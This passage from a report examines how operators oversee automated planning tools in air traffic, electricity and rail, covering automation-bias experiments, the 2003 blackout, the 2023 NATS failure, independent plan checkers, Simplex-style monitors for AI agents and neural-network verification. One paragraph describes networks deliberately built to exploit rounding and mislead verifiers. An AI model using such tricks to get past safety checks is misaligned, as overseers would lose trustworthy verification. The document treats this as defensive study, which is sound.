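Control rooms could also misread their own records. If a dispatcher accepts a plan because accepting is the quickest way to open the editing screen, the log will show agreement. A company that wants to measure over-reliance should record what the operator did next as well as which button they pressed.

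Participants who had the extra feature also opened more diagrams, and in the simpler scenario with an error they took longer to respond. The feature seems to have made them keener to take over by showing them more ways to solve each problem. That may be good when there is plenty of time and the software's advice is mediocre, but it is less helpful if the software is meant to save a busy controller's time.

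Other researchers have tried a vertical display, which shows aircraft from the side so that their heights are easier to compare. It offset part of the loss in performance when an aid first failed. It could not have helped in the Delft experiment, where every aircraft flew at the same height.

Explanations have mostly helped people understand the traffic and diagnose a fault, but have had much less effect on whether they accept advice. An explanation can help someone catch an error only if it contains information that the error has not affected. In the Delft experiment, that information was the radar position, and the extra feature helped because it made that position easier to compare with the wrong one. Text describing the software's reasoning would have repeated the wrong position.

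### How far the results apply to control rooms

Only one of these experiments, Metzger and Parasuraman's, tested professionals with a tool that made mistakes, so its result matters more than its age suggests. Shannon's controllers, the Swedish controllers and MAHALO's participants all received safe solutions. Strickland, Griffiths and Borst used tools that gave wrong advice or missed conflicts, but their participants were students, volunteers or university staff.

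It is hard to say which way using students instead of professionals biases the results. Professionals know what safe traffic looks like and have much more to lose, so they may catch errors that a student would miss. But they also have habits, and may have years of experience with tools that nearly always work, which could lead them to miss errors. Bainbridge's argument about lost skills concerns people who have stopped practising a task, so experiments on students who have just learned it cannot show that effect.

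The number of participants matters much more when five controllers make 20 decisions between them than it does in Strickland and colleagues' experiment, because each person in that experiment made so many decisions.

Most of the experiments also simplified the job. Aircraft often stayed at one height, and participants clicked on instructions instead of speaking to pilots. The Shannon scenarios lasted two minutes and ran at four times real speed. Sessions remain short in newer work. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a simulation in which the automation malfunctions for a phase of only eight minutes. This shows how people respond to trouble, but boredom and growing familiarity are unlikely to have much effect in that time.

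These experiments differ from the use of planning tools most in the size of the decision. Participants usually judged one conflict or one instruction, whereas SMART may propose routes for many flights at once and a GridOptions plan covers a whole day. Errors in a plan should be harder to catch, because the person checking it has to find the faulty part, and two parts that look fine separately may clash. But a planner may have an hour and a simulator, while Strickland's participants had eight seconds. Their 27% error rate is therefore not an estimate of how many bad timetables or switching plans an operator would approve.

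The missing experiment would give professional planners complete plans, a few of them faulty, and their usual time and tools. The GridOptions user study came close, but it included no faulty plans.

### Whether rarer failures are harder to catch

The aids in these experiments failed far more often than anyone would tolerate in a control room. Strickland's aid was wrong in one decision out of ten, Griffiths's software missed one conflict in five, and more than a third of the advice in the Delft experiment was wrong. If a tool instead gave one bad recommendation in 10,000 and a controller received 50 per shift, the controller would see a bad one about every 200 shifts, or roughly once a year.

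Operators may miss a larger share of a reliable tool's failures than the laboratory miss rates suggest. The usual argument is that rarer failures are harder to catch because people stop expecting them. In the most extreme form, which researchers call the first-failure effect, people respond worst the first time a trusted aid goes wrong. A developer could argue instead that the laboratory results exaggerate the danger, because a reliable tool fails less often.

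There is decent evidence for the reply, though most of it comes from outside air traffic control:

- In an experiment with pilots, automation failed in either 75% or 25% of test trials. The pilots were better at identifying and diagnosing failures when they were more frequent.
- In a flight simulation lasting 30 minutes, the automation failed only once. More people noticed the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than if it came in the last ten.
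- People who had received false diagnoses from an aid during training later checked its diagnoses more carefully than people who had only heard that it could be wrong.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* examines a slower kind of failure, in which an aid becomes less reliable without warning. Its 60 participants used aids that were initially right 75% or 90% of the time, and whose accuracy then fell by up to ten percentage points. People were less likely to report a small decline when the aid had started at 90%.

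Statistically, the decline from 90% should have been easier to notice. Over 100 decisions, a drop from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors from 10 to 15, when chance alone typically moves the count by about 3. A drop from 75% to 70% raises it from 25 to 30, when chance moves it by more than 4. People may have been more willing to excuse the better aid's errors. But those with the poorer aid may also have reported a problem sooner because they were already seeing many errors, rather than because they were better at noticing the change.

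This evidence supports the claim that people catch a smaller share of failures as failures become less common. Even the single-failure experiments lasted hours at most, so they don't show how small that share becomes at one failure a year. A more reliable tool may still be safer, because it can leave fewer undetected failures in total even if people miss a larger share of them. Determining whether it does requires a risk calculation.

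The training result suggests a practical way to keep people alert. Airport security systems already insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. A grid company or railway could similarly insert an occasional faulty plan among those for the next day, and withdraw it before anyone could carry it out. These tests would also measure how many bad plans its operators catch. For decisions about live traffic, such tests should be run in a simulator.

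## The 2003 North American blackout and the 2023 United Kingdom flight-plan failure

Official investigations of the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 and the failure of the UK's flight-plan software on 28 August 2023 show what happens when software fails on an ordinary working day after years of service. Laboratory experiments cannot show this. Neither failure involved AI, and the software that failed did not propose plans. But operators depended on it, as they would on an optimiser, and the investigators recorded how the operators coped without it.

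### 2003: alarms that stopped without warning

The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon minute by minute from computer records, interviews and recorded telephone calls.

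Nobody can watch every measurement on a grid, so software checks them and raises an alarm when a switch changes position or a value passes its limit. FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the fault lay in software with four million lines of code. At 14:41 the main server failed. A backup automatically took over its work, including the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later.

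Most of the control system still collected correct measurements and sent them to neighbouring companies. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have searched the displays by hand, though slowly. But the alarm system had no alarm for its own failure, so the control room was as quiet as it would have been if nothing were wrong. Pen charts driven by the same computers kept scrolling but drew flat lines, and apparently nobody noticed. One operator's log has an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it at the time or later.

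FirstEnergy's IT staff knew the servers had failed because they received an automatic page each time. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The IT staff did not check with the operators that alarms were arriving again, and the investigators found no sign that they had told the control room about the failure.

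At 15:05 a major line touched an overgrown tree and disconnected, although it was carrying only 44% of its rated limit. No other line was above its normal rating, but the grid was no longer N-1 secure, because losing one more line would have overloaded another. FirstEnergy had software that could check for this, and operators were expected to consult it when they had questions about the state of the grid. They had worried about low voltages since 13:13 and had asked power stations for help, but they did not think this was unusual for a day of high demand. The investigators concluded that nobody consulted the software all afternoon. A second major line disconnected after touching trees at 15:32, and a third did the same at 15:41.

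### Telephone calls that contradicted the screens

The operators received plenty of warnings by telephone. AEP, in the table, is a neighbouring grid company that shared a line with FirstEnergy.

| Time | Caller and message | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP: the shared line briefly disconnected at 14:27 | The operators had seen nothing and did not pursue it |
| 15:19 | AEP: equipment at the site confirms it | No alarms, so no problem |
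| 15:35 | Power stations and another control centre: voltage spikes and triggered fault recorders | Something is wrong, but it is probably "somebody else's problem" |
| 15:42 | A nuclear power station: the voltage is still swinging | At about this time, an operator tells the IT staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:45 | AEP: the shared line is now out of service | The operators check the switches and accept it |

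Nobody in FirstEnergy's control room reported the fault to the IT staff until 88 minutes after the last alarm. The missing alarms also misled staff at another company, AEP, whose own equipment was working. After the 15:19 call, AEP's staff treated their own evidence as a "fluke", although their technician had verified it at the substation.

Trusting the screens over a caller is usually sensible, and some of the callers were wrong. A tree-trimming crew confused two adjacent lines and reported a fault on the one that FirstEnergy's screens correctly showed was still carrying power. The operators also rarely shared what callers told them. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall from the others.

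These were omission errors, as in the highlighter experiment, but the alarms had failed before. A FirstEnergy employee who had worked as an operator told investigators that alarms often failed or arrived late. Experience of past failures does not help operators much if they can't tell a failed alarm system from a normal period without alarms.

### The regional coordinator

MISO, the reliability coordinator for much of the Midwest, was supposed to notice problems that a single company missed. It relied on a state estimator, a program that reconstructs the grid's condition from measurements. At 12:15 the estimator gave a poor result because it was treating a disconnected line as in service. An analyst switched off the automatic runs, which took place every five minutes, and corrected the error by about 13:00, but then went to lunch and forgot to switch the runs back on.

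MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40. By then another line had disconnected, and the estimator failed again because it did not automatically receive data from that line's area. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, and the mistake was not corrected until a telephone call at about 15:30. The estimator was back in full automatic operation at 16:04.

Another MISO tool kept running but still treated FirstEnergy's first lost line as available, so it did not predict the overload that followed the loss of the second. This failure is the closest to what could happen with an optimiser, because a search based on an outdated model of the grid can finish on time and produce a plausible plan for a grid that has since changed.

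### Would working alarms have prevented the blackout?

At 16:05:57 automatic protection disconnected another heavily overloaded line, and the failure spread across the north-east within minutes. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have averted the wider blackout, although it warned that it might already have been too late by 15:46. The cut would have been about an eighth of the power FirstEnergy's customers were using. The company had no automatic scheme for making it, and its operators had never experienced a major disturbance or trained for one in a simulator.

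Working alarms would have given FirstEnergy's operators a chance to respond, but little time. Industry rules allowed 30 minutes to restore N-1 security, and the second line failed 27 minutes after the first. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the industry's reliability council, attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. This seems right, since FirstEnergy had also let the trees near its lines grow too tall.

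Several of the task force's 46 recommendations concern the tools. The task force wanted grid companies to train both operators and IT staff to recognise abnormal behaviour in their software, and independent testers to certify control systems every year. IT staff at FirstEnergy and MISO were not to do anything that affected how well a monitoring tool worked unless the operators knew and agreed. NERC had already ordered at least five days of realistic emergency training a year for everyone who runs or monitors the grid in real time.

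### 2023: one flight plan stops two systems

NATS uses a program called FPRSA-R to extract the UK part of each flight plan and pass it to controllers. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. An independent panel explained what happened next in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written for the UK's aviation regulator:

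1. Eurocontrol had added extra waypoints to the airline's plan, as it normally does.
2. FPRSA-R found where the flight would enter UK airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave.
3. It rejected the first two candidates because they were among the added waypoints and did not appear in the airline's original plan.
4. The next candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
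5. FPRSA-R accepted the match, which meant that the flight left UK airspace long before it entered. It treated this as corrupt data and shut itself down so that nothing false could reach the controllers.

The backup took over and processed the same plan. It had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software and shut down for the same reason. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables both the main system and the backup. FirstEnergy lost its second server in a similar way.

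FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the design documents covered duplicate waypoints but the necessary logic was missed during coding. NATS provided new information about the cause in July 2024, after the panel had written its main report, so this explanation may be incomplete.

The faulty message stayed at the front of the queue, and FPRSA-R stopped again every time engineers reconnected it. The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and arrived at 11:47. NATS did not bring in the supplier until more than four hours after the failure, and the supplier estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

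### Falling back on manual entry

Staff had started entering flight data by hand as soon as the system stopped. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. Controllers also had four hours of stored plans, but these gradually became inaccurate as flights changed their routes and times, so staff concentrated on updating the plans of aircraft already in the air.

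From 11:00, NATS and Eurocontrol limited traffic to 360 flights an hour across UK airspace. They later reduced the limit to 60, and then to 30 at 13:00. They lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. Nobody reported a safety incident resulting from the failure, but it disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled, and about 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours. Some did not complete their journeys until the following weekend.

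The panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to review its software testing, its use of identical software in backups and its arrangements for working at reduced capacity, and to match engineers' shifts to the amount of traffic. It also asked NATS to warn airlines earlier, since they had received no formal notice for more than two hours. It wanted the whole industry to rehearse major incidents regularly.

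The panel thought FPRSA-R should have been designed to set the bad plan aside and carry on. NATS argued that stopping was safest because the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. A reasonable compromise would be to set aside the first few plans that fail for a person to examine, and stop only if more fail in quick succession.

### A sign that the tool is alive and current

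The NATS failure disrupted many people's holidays, but it was much safer than FirstEnergy's. NATS knew at once that it had lost most of its capacity to process flights, so it could reduce traffic to a level its staff could handle, whereas FirstEnergy's operators did not know they had lost awareness of the grid.

An optimiser can easily fail silently, as FirstEnergy's alarms did. If it proposes no changes, the current plan may be the best available, or the program may have crashed. Some of the grid agents in the competitions were designed to do nothing for long periods. The operator's screen should therefore show when the optimiser last completed a search, and the age of the measurements and forecast it used.

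FirstEnergy's diagnostics showed that the program was running while the alarms were frozen, so a light showing that a program is running is not enough. A better test is to feed in a small artificial problem at regular intervals and check that the right answer reaches the operator's screen. If FirstEnergy had sent a test alarm every minute and treated three missing ones as a failure, its operators would have known the alarms were frozen by about 14:17, 48 minutes before they lost the first line. The warning has to go to the operators as well as the IT staff.

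### A backup that fails differently

A second copy of an optimiser protects against a broken computer but not against a software error or an input that neither copy can process. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar. It told the panel that doing this more widely would be expensive, and knew of no other air traffic provider that did it for flight plans.

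Planning tools can use a simpler backup, because it does not have to be as good as the optimiser. It could be the last plan an operator checked, a set of simple dispatching rules, or a fixed shortlist like the one TenneT used. These backups produce worse plans but are unlikely to crash for the same reason as the optimiser. Both can still rely on the same bad forecast.

Designers can also prevent the backup from receiving the input that stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that FPRSA-R should have worked this way.

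### Staff who can work without it

NATS estimated that keeping 80% of normal capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75–100 million, so the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one such failure every seven to nine years. Little of the failure's cost fell on NATS, which expected a penalty of about £1.8 million. But NATS warned that so much manual entry would introduce more errors, and the panel accepted that the extra staffing was not justified on safety or cost grounds.

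The realistic alternative is to cut traffic or electricity demand to what people can handle. Airports can hold flights on the ground and railways can hold trains at stations, but a grid company can reduce demand quickly only by cutting off customers or paying them to use less. An optimiser can also make the cut larger. If dispatchers can manage 14 trains an hour through a junction by hand and the optimiser has allowed the railway to schedule 20, the railway has to remove six an hour whenever the optimiser fails.

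Flight restrictions have to start early. NATS estimated that it could work by hand for about two hours before it had to restrict flights. In the 2023 failure, the restrictions began after nearly two and a half hours and did not apply to aircraft already in the air or departing from outside Europe. A company that waits to see whether the next repair works may therefore have too much traffic and no quick way to reduce it.

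Neither investigation measured whether operators had lost skills through relying on software, which was Bainbridge's concern. But NATS's experience suggests that routine practice matters. Staff at its Swanwick centre regularly corrected the few plans that FPRSA-R rejected, and could enter full plans when the system failed. The Prestwick centre also had terminals, but its staff made only minor edits and had no training in entering full plans, so they could not share the work.

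Companies that introduce optimisers could schedule some quiet shifts without them and record how much traffic the staff handle. This would keep staff in practice and give managers a tested figure for how far to cut traffic when the optimiser fails.

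## Checking the plan instead of the optimiser

A backup helps when the optimiser stops, but not when it keeps running and produces an unsafe plan. Nobody can inspect a large optimiser or neural network closely enough to rule that out. A company can instead use an independent checker, which is a separate program or safety system that tests every finished plan against safety limits, however the plan was made. Railway interlocking does this for route requests, and GridOptions' final load flow calculation does it for switching plans.

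The company then has to trust the checker, which is much simpler than the optimiser and rarely needs to change. A bad plan can still pass if the checker and the optimiser both have the same error.

### What a checker tests

On a power grid, the checker runs an AC load flow for each hour of the plan, then repeats it with each component out of service. A 24-hour plan for a grid with 200 lines needs 24 × 201 = 4,824 load flows. Control rooms also repeat this analysis during the day, often every five or ten minutes, according to EPRI, an American electricity research institute.

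An air traffic checker looks for aircraft that would come too close. The method in *Solution space path planning* (2026) splits each path into segments and compares those that two aircraft would fly at the same time. It skips pairs that are obviously far apart and calculates the smallest separation for the rest. If $\mathbf{r}$ is one aircraft's position relative to the other and $\mathbf{v}$ is its relative velocity, they are closest at time

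$$t^* = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}$$

Suppose one aircraft flies east at 8 nautical miles a minute. Another starts 40 miles east and 32 miles north of the first and flies south at the same speed. They are closest after 4.5 minutes, when they are 5.7 miles apart, so the plan passes the five-mile test.

A railway checker tests whether any two trains would need the same track at the same time. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) does this for each track detection section, the shortest length of track on which equipment can detect a train. A quicker test, in *An approach to the timetabling problem in deregulated railway markets* (2025), compares the trains' times at the two ends of a shared route. If train A runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and train B from 10:05 to 10:25, they are five minutes apart at both ends, but B starts behind A and finishes ahead, so it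 would have to overtake A on the same track. Tests like this can miss conflicts inside large stations, where the checker may need detailed data on each route.

A plan that fails a check does not always have to be remade from scratch. *Effects of Social Interactions in Self-Organising Railway Traffic Management* (2026) simulates trains that work out their own schedules, which a central unit then merges and checks. Small timing changes could often fix the remaining conflicts, and a conventional optimiser handled the rest.

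### Why checking is usually easier than searching

Lehmann, Grastien and Van Hentenryck (2014) proved in *The Complexity of DC-Switching Problems* that choosing which lines to switch is NP-complete, even with the simplified DC load flow. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but no known method finds an answer quickly in every case.

*GO Competition Challenge 3* (Holzer, Elbert and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an American competition in which teams wrote optimisers to decide which power stations to run over periods of up to about ten days. One team built its optimiser in about six weeks, and the teams kept some details confidential. The organisers could still judge every plan, because their own program tested each one and scored infeasible plans zero.

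But "feasible" had a narrow meaning. To make sure that every problem had a solution, the organisers let plans break line limits, and even the balance between supply and demand, but penalised them for it. They called a plan "engineering feasible" only if it met all the limits. Operators need to know which meaning applies when a tool marks a plan as feasible.

Some checks also take a lot of computation. A grid with 200 lines has 200 possible single-line outages but 19,900 possible pairs of outages. Testing one plan cannot show that it is the best or, if the optimiser fails to find an acceptable plan, that none exists.

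### Optimisers that prove their results

If an optimiser reports that no acceptable plan exists, operators may act on that result, for instance by paying for redispatch. A proof-producing optimiser records its reasoning steps so that a separate program can check them without repeating the search.

Suppose three trains want the same slot and each pair conflicts somewhere. Let $x_i$ be 1 if train $i$ runs and 0 if it does not. Then

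$$x_1+x_2\le 1,\qquad x_2+x_3\le 1,\qquad x_1+x_3\le 1$$

Adding these and dividing by two gives $x_1+x_2+x_3\le 1.5$. The number of trains is a whole number, so at most one can run, and a plan that runs one train is the best possible. The proof checker only has to verify an addition, a division and a rounding.

Such proofs have caught errors in established software. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, wrongly labelled its answer optimal on four test problems. Recording proofs typically added about 11% to the running time, but checking a proof took nearly six times as long as solving the problem. That delay is acceptable when planning next year's timetable, but too long for a dispatcher who has three minutes to decide.

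*Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (Jabs, Berg and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to problems with several objectives. Its optimiser finds a plan for every efficient trade-off and proves that none is missing. GridOptions' users have no guarantee that their list is complete.

The methods work best for yes-or-no choices with linear constraints, so they suit ordering trains better than AC load flows. They also prove results only about the mathematical problem. *RPX* (2026), for example, certifies optimisation models that AI agents have rewritten, but checking whether the original model matches what the user wanted requires a separate test.

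### Monitors that switch to a simpler method

When software acts too quickly for anyone to review each decision, engineers can use the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *GURU* (2026) adapts this design to AI agents, with a set of rules as the monitor and validated conventional software, such as a solver, as the safe controller. The agent for local grids works in much the same way, handing over to a conventional optimiser when its confidence is low.

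The monitor has to switch to the simpler method while that method can still succeed. If a line will disconnect in 15 minutes and the simpler method needs 10, the monitor has to switch within five. It may also have to check more than the next action. For self-driving vehicles, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether each command leaves the rest of the journey possible. A grid monitor could similarly block a switching action that relieves one line now but leaves no workable plan for the evening peak.

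Monitors can also contain errors, but their small size makes them easier to verify. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool for verifying them. Its developers used the tool on a monitor that warns when a drone is too close to other aircraft.

### Proving that a neural network is safe

Another approach is to prove facts about a neural network before anyone uses it. Much of this research concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells a drone whether and how sharply to turn. The original design looked up its answers in tables of more than 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers proposed replacing the tables with 45 small neural networks that need about 3 MB, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

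A verifier tries to prove a statement about every input in a range, which testing cannot do. Suppose a tiny network computes

$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 2, and the verifier has to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. The first term can be as high as 2 and the second as low as 0, so this simple estimate allows $y$ to reach 2 and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the range at $x=1$. Below 1, the second term is zero and $y=x$, which is at most 1. Above 1, $y=x-(x-1)=1$. The statement holds in both halves, so the proof is complete. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units of this kind, and in the worst case each unit doubles the number of cases.

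Early ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that three tools settled all 186 standard questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). The required property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

These questions concern single decisions, such as whether the network orders a turn when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. They worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether any could start from a safe distance, and found examples within a minute. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flew straight. In one example, the drone was already moving clear when the network turned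 it back into the other aircraft's path.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a version of the system that rounded its inputs, and only when they restricted the aircraft's speeds. One proof required the drone to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, although the design range starts at 100. Another held each aircraft to one speed. A planning tool could have the same problem, since a proof that each switching action is acceptable would not show that the grid will run all day without failing.

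Verifiers can now handle some neural networks built for power grids. The 2026 competition included networks that predict how to run power stations, and the best tool settled 98.6% of the questions about whether their plans stayed close enough to the grid's limits. But those questions covered only small changes around known patterns of demand. On a set of image-recognition networks that included deliberately hard cases, the best tool settled 63%. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or not properly supported, although the winner did so only once.

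A proof may also not apply to the network that a company actually runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers analyse an idealised network with exact numbers, while real computers round them. The researchers deliberately built networks that exploited this difference to mislead every verifier they tested. Accidental differences would probably be much smaller. Checking each finished plan largely avoids the problem, because the checker tests the numbers that the network produced.

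### What a checker misses

A checker will pass a bad plan if it uses the same wrong forecast as the optimiser. If the forecast puts a line at 96% of its limit and the real flow is 10% higher, the line will reach nearly 106%.

An optimiser and its checker can also share a wrong assumption. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish TSO, reported that in its daily calculations it always assumed generators would meet their legal obligations. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European TSOs, found that some conventional generators had diverged from voltage control requirements. A checker that relied on the same assumption as the optimiser would not have caught the error.

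The same blackout involved a hazard outside the usual model. Operators had calmed oscillations by changing the network and reducing power exchanges. These changes raised the voltage, but it was still within the permitted range. Many generators were holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. At 12:32:57, protection equipment disconnected 355 MW of generation near Granada. The voltage rose further, more generators disconnected, and 24 seconds later Spain lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

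Standard N-1 analysis calculates the settled state of the grid after an outage. As Albustami and Taha (2025) explain in *The Iberian Blackout*, it does not model the seconds before the grid settles or include the voltages at which equipment inside each power station disconnects. They designed a check that includes both. In simulations, it flagged every event that caused further disconnections within the short period it covered. But they designed it after the blackout, when they knew which hazard to look for. ENTSO-E describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe, so a checker built a year earlier would probably have left this hazard out.

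Checkers also do not detect when the optimiser's goal omits something important. An optimiser that minimises total passenger delay may hold the same rural train every evening because few people are on it. The plan passes the check every time because no trains conflict.

A valid plan can also leave no slack. If the southbound aircraft in the earlier example is 7.5 seconds late, the two aircraft will pass 4.95 miles apart and break the limit. On a railway with a minimum headway of three minutes, a plan for 20 trains exactly three minutes apart is valid. If the first train is four minutes late, so are the other 19, for a total delay of 80 minutes. With trains four minutes apart, the total is 10 minutes. A checker should therefore show how close a plan comes to each limit, and test the plan with plausible delays and forecast errors.

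### When the checker and the operator miss the same plans

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is unsafe, the checker misses 1% of unsafe plans, and the operator misses 50% of those that reach them. If the two layers are independent, the share of plans that are unsafe and get through is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times 0.01\times 0.5=\frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Now suppose the fault is in data that the optimiser and the checker share. The checker misses it every time, and the operator, reassured by the checker's approval, misses it 90% of the time.

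| Unsafe plans per million | Independent layers | Fault in shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by the optimiser | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after the checker | 10 | 1,000 |
| Left after the operator | 5 | 900 |

Shared faults can account for most of the risk even when they are rare. If they cause 1% of unsafe plans, about 14 unsafe plans per million get past the checker, and nine of those come from shared faults. A checker that was ten times better at catching the other faults would only reduce the total to 9.5. Spending the money on a second source of data would probably help more.

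The figures for the operator are the least certain. In one experiment, students accepted 27% of wrong advice about single conflicts, but there is no comparable figure for professionals reviewing complete plans. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), which gives guidance for self-driving vehicles, advises developers not to assume that failures are independent and, where possible, to use experimental data on how they coincide.

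### How many safe plans prove a low failure rate

A developer might prefer to rely on a long record of safe plans. If each plan has a probability $p$ of being unsafe, the chance of $n$ safe plans in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a million, $n$ must be large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}=3{,}000{,}000$$

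For example, a tool that produces one plan a day would need to run for more than 8,000 years without a failure. At 500 plans a day, it would still need about 16 years, and a major software update could make the earlier record irrelevant.

Simulation can provide three million plans much faster, but the result applies only to the mix of situations simulated. Bak and Tran also tested the ACAS Xu networks with random encounters, in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft were at the same height, there were about 17 near-collisions per batch. When they started at different heights, the average was 0.07 per batch, so more than nine in ten batches had no near-collisions even though the fault was present. If real traffic produced those rare situations more often than the random encounters did, the true failure rate would be higher than the simulated rate.

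Weaker claims need far fewer trials. To show with the same confidence that operators miss fewer than 10% of faulty plans, a company needs to see them catch 29 in a row, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%.

### Claiming credit for human review

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer has to decide whether the operator's review counts as one of the protections. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists ways an argument that relies on monitors can fail, including too little independence between safeguards and treating a human as a safeguard without addressing what that involves.

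The cautious choice is to claim no credit for the operator's review, so that the argument holds even if the operator accepts every plan. In the illustration, this raises the figure for independent layers only from 5 to 10 in a million. The figure for shared faults rises from 900 to 1,000 in a million, so the review was contributing little there. The company would need another protection against shared faults, such as a second forecast or a narrower role for the optimiser.

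Giving operators a reject button does not show that they will use it when they should, and neither does making them legally responsible. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that human operators bear ultimate responsibility for safety in air traffic, but this does not show how many bad plans they would notice. A long record of accepted plans is also weak evidence that operators would reject a bad one, because the log looks the same whether they reviewed the plans carefully or accepted them out of habit.

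To justify credit for its operators' review, a company has to measure how many faulty plans they catch, for example by planting some among the real ones. The planted plans should carry the checker's approval, because the operator's review matters most when the checker has wrongly passed a plan. Their faults should include wrong forecasts and missing facts as well as overloads. Evidence about how developers trained the software, which aviation regulators increasingly ask for, cannot replace this test.

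An operator may notice a fault and still accept the plan. For example, an engineer who doubts the forecast may have no other source of information, or no time to find another plan. The company should therefore count a fault as caught only if the operator rejects or repairs the plan in time and the new plan passes the checker. It also has to count the good plans that operators reject, because an operator who rejected every plan would reject every faulty one.

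Twenty-nine catches would support a claim only about similar faults, operators and working conditions. Catching bad plans on a quiet evening with an hour to decide would not show that operators could catch them in three minutes during a storm. The company would also have to repeat the test regularly, because operators may check less carefully as the optimiser improves and they see fewer bad plans.

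## Certification and legal duties in aviation, electricity and rail

A company that treats its operators' review as a safeguard should know what share of faulty plans they catch, but none of the main rules in aviation, electricity or rail sets a minimum. Regulators instead ask for training, clear displays and a way to override the software, which are easier to inspect.

Certification and legal requirements vary greatly by sector. Aviation has the most detailed draft rules on AI. Electricity supply is the only one of the three sectors where the EU's AI Act can impose its high-risk duties directly on a planning tool. Railways mostly use a risk-assessment method from 2013 that applies to any significant change, whether or not it involves software.

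### EASA's levels of AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the EU's technical aviation safety rules and certifies aircraft and some air traffic equipment. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much it leaves to the person. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the subdivisions, and the air traffic examples in the table are illustrative.

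| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person take in information | Highlights two aircraft that may conflict |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Recommends a heading |
| 2A | Cooperates, acting under human oversight | Sends the heading to the pilot unless the controller cancels it |
| 2B | Collaborates on a shared task | Handles some of the aircraft in a sector and agrees solutions with the controller |
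| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Runs a sector with a supervisor on call |
| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Runs a sector alone |

A single software setting can raise a tool's level. In the Delft experiment, the software carried out its own advice after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it, which looks more like Level 2A than Level 1B.

EASA's levels classify AI tools by how much authority they have, not by danger or time pressure. A tool that suggests tomorrow's routes and one that suggests a turn two minutes before a conflict are both Level 1B, although the second tool's user can check far less. EASA told Halldale that it treats safety impact as a separate criterion when deciding how much evidence to ask for.

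### The proposal of November 2025

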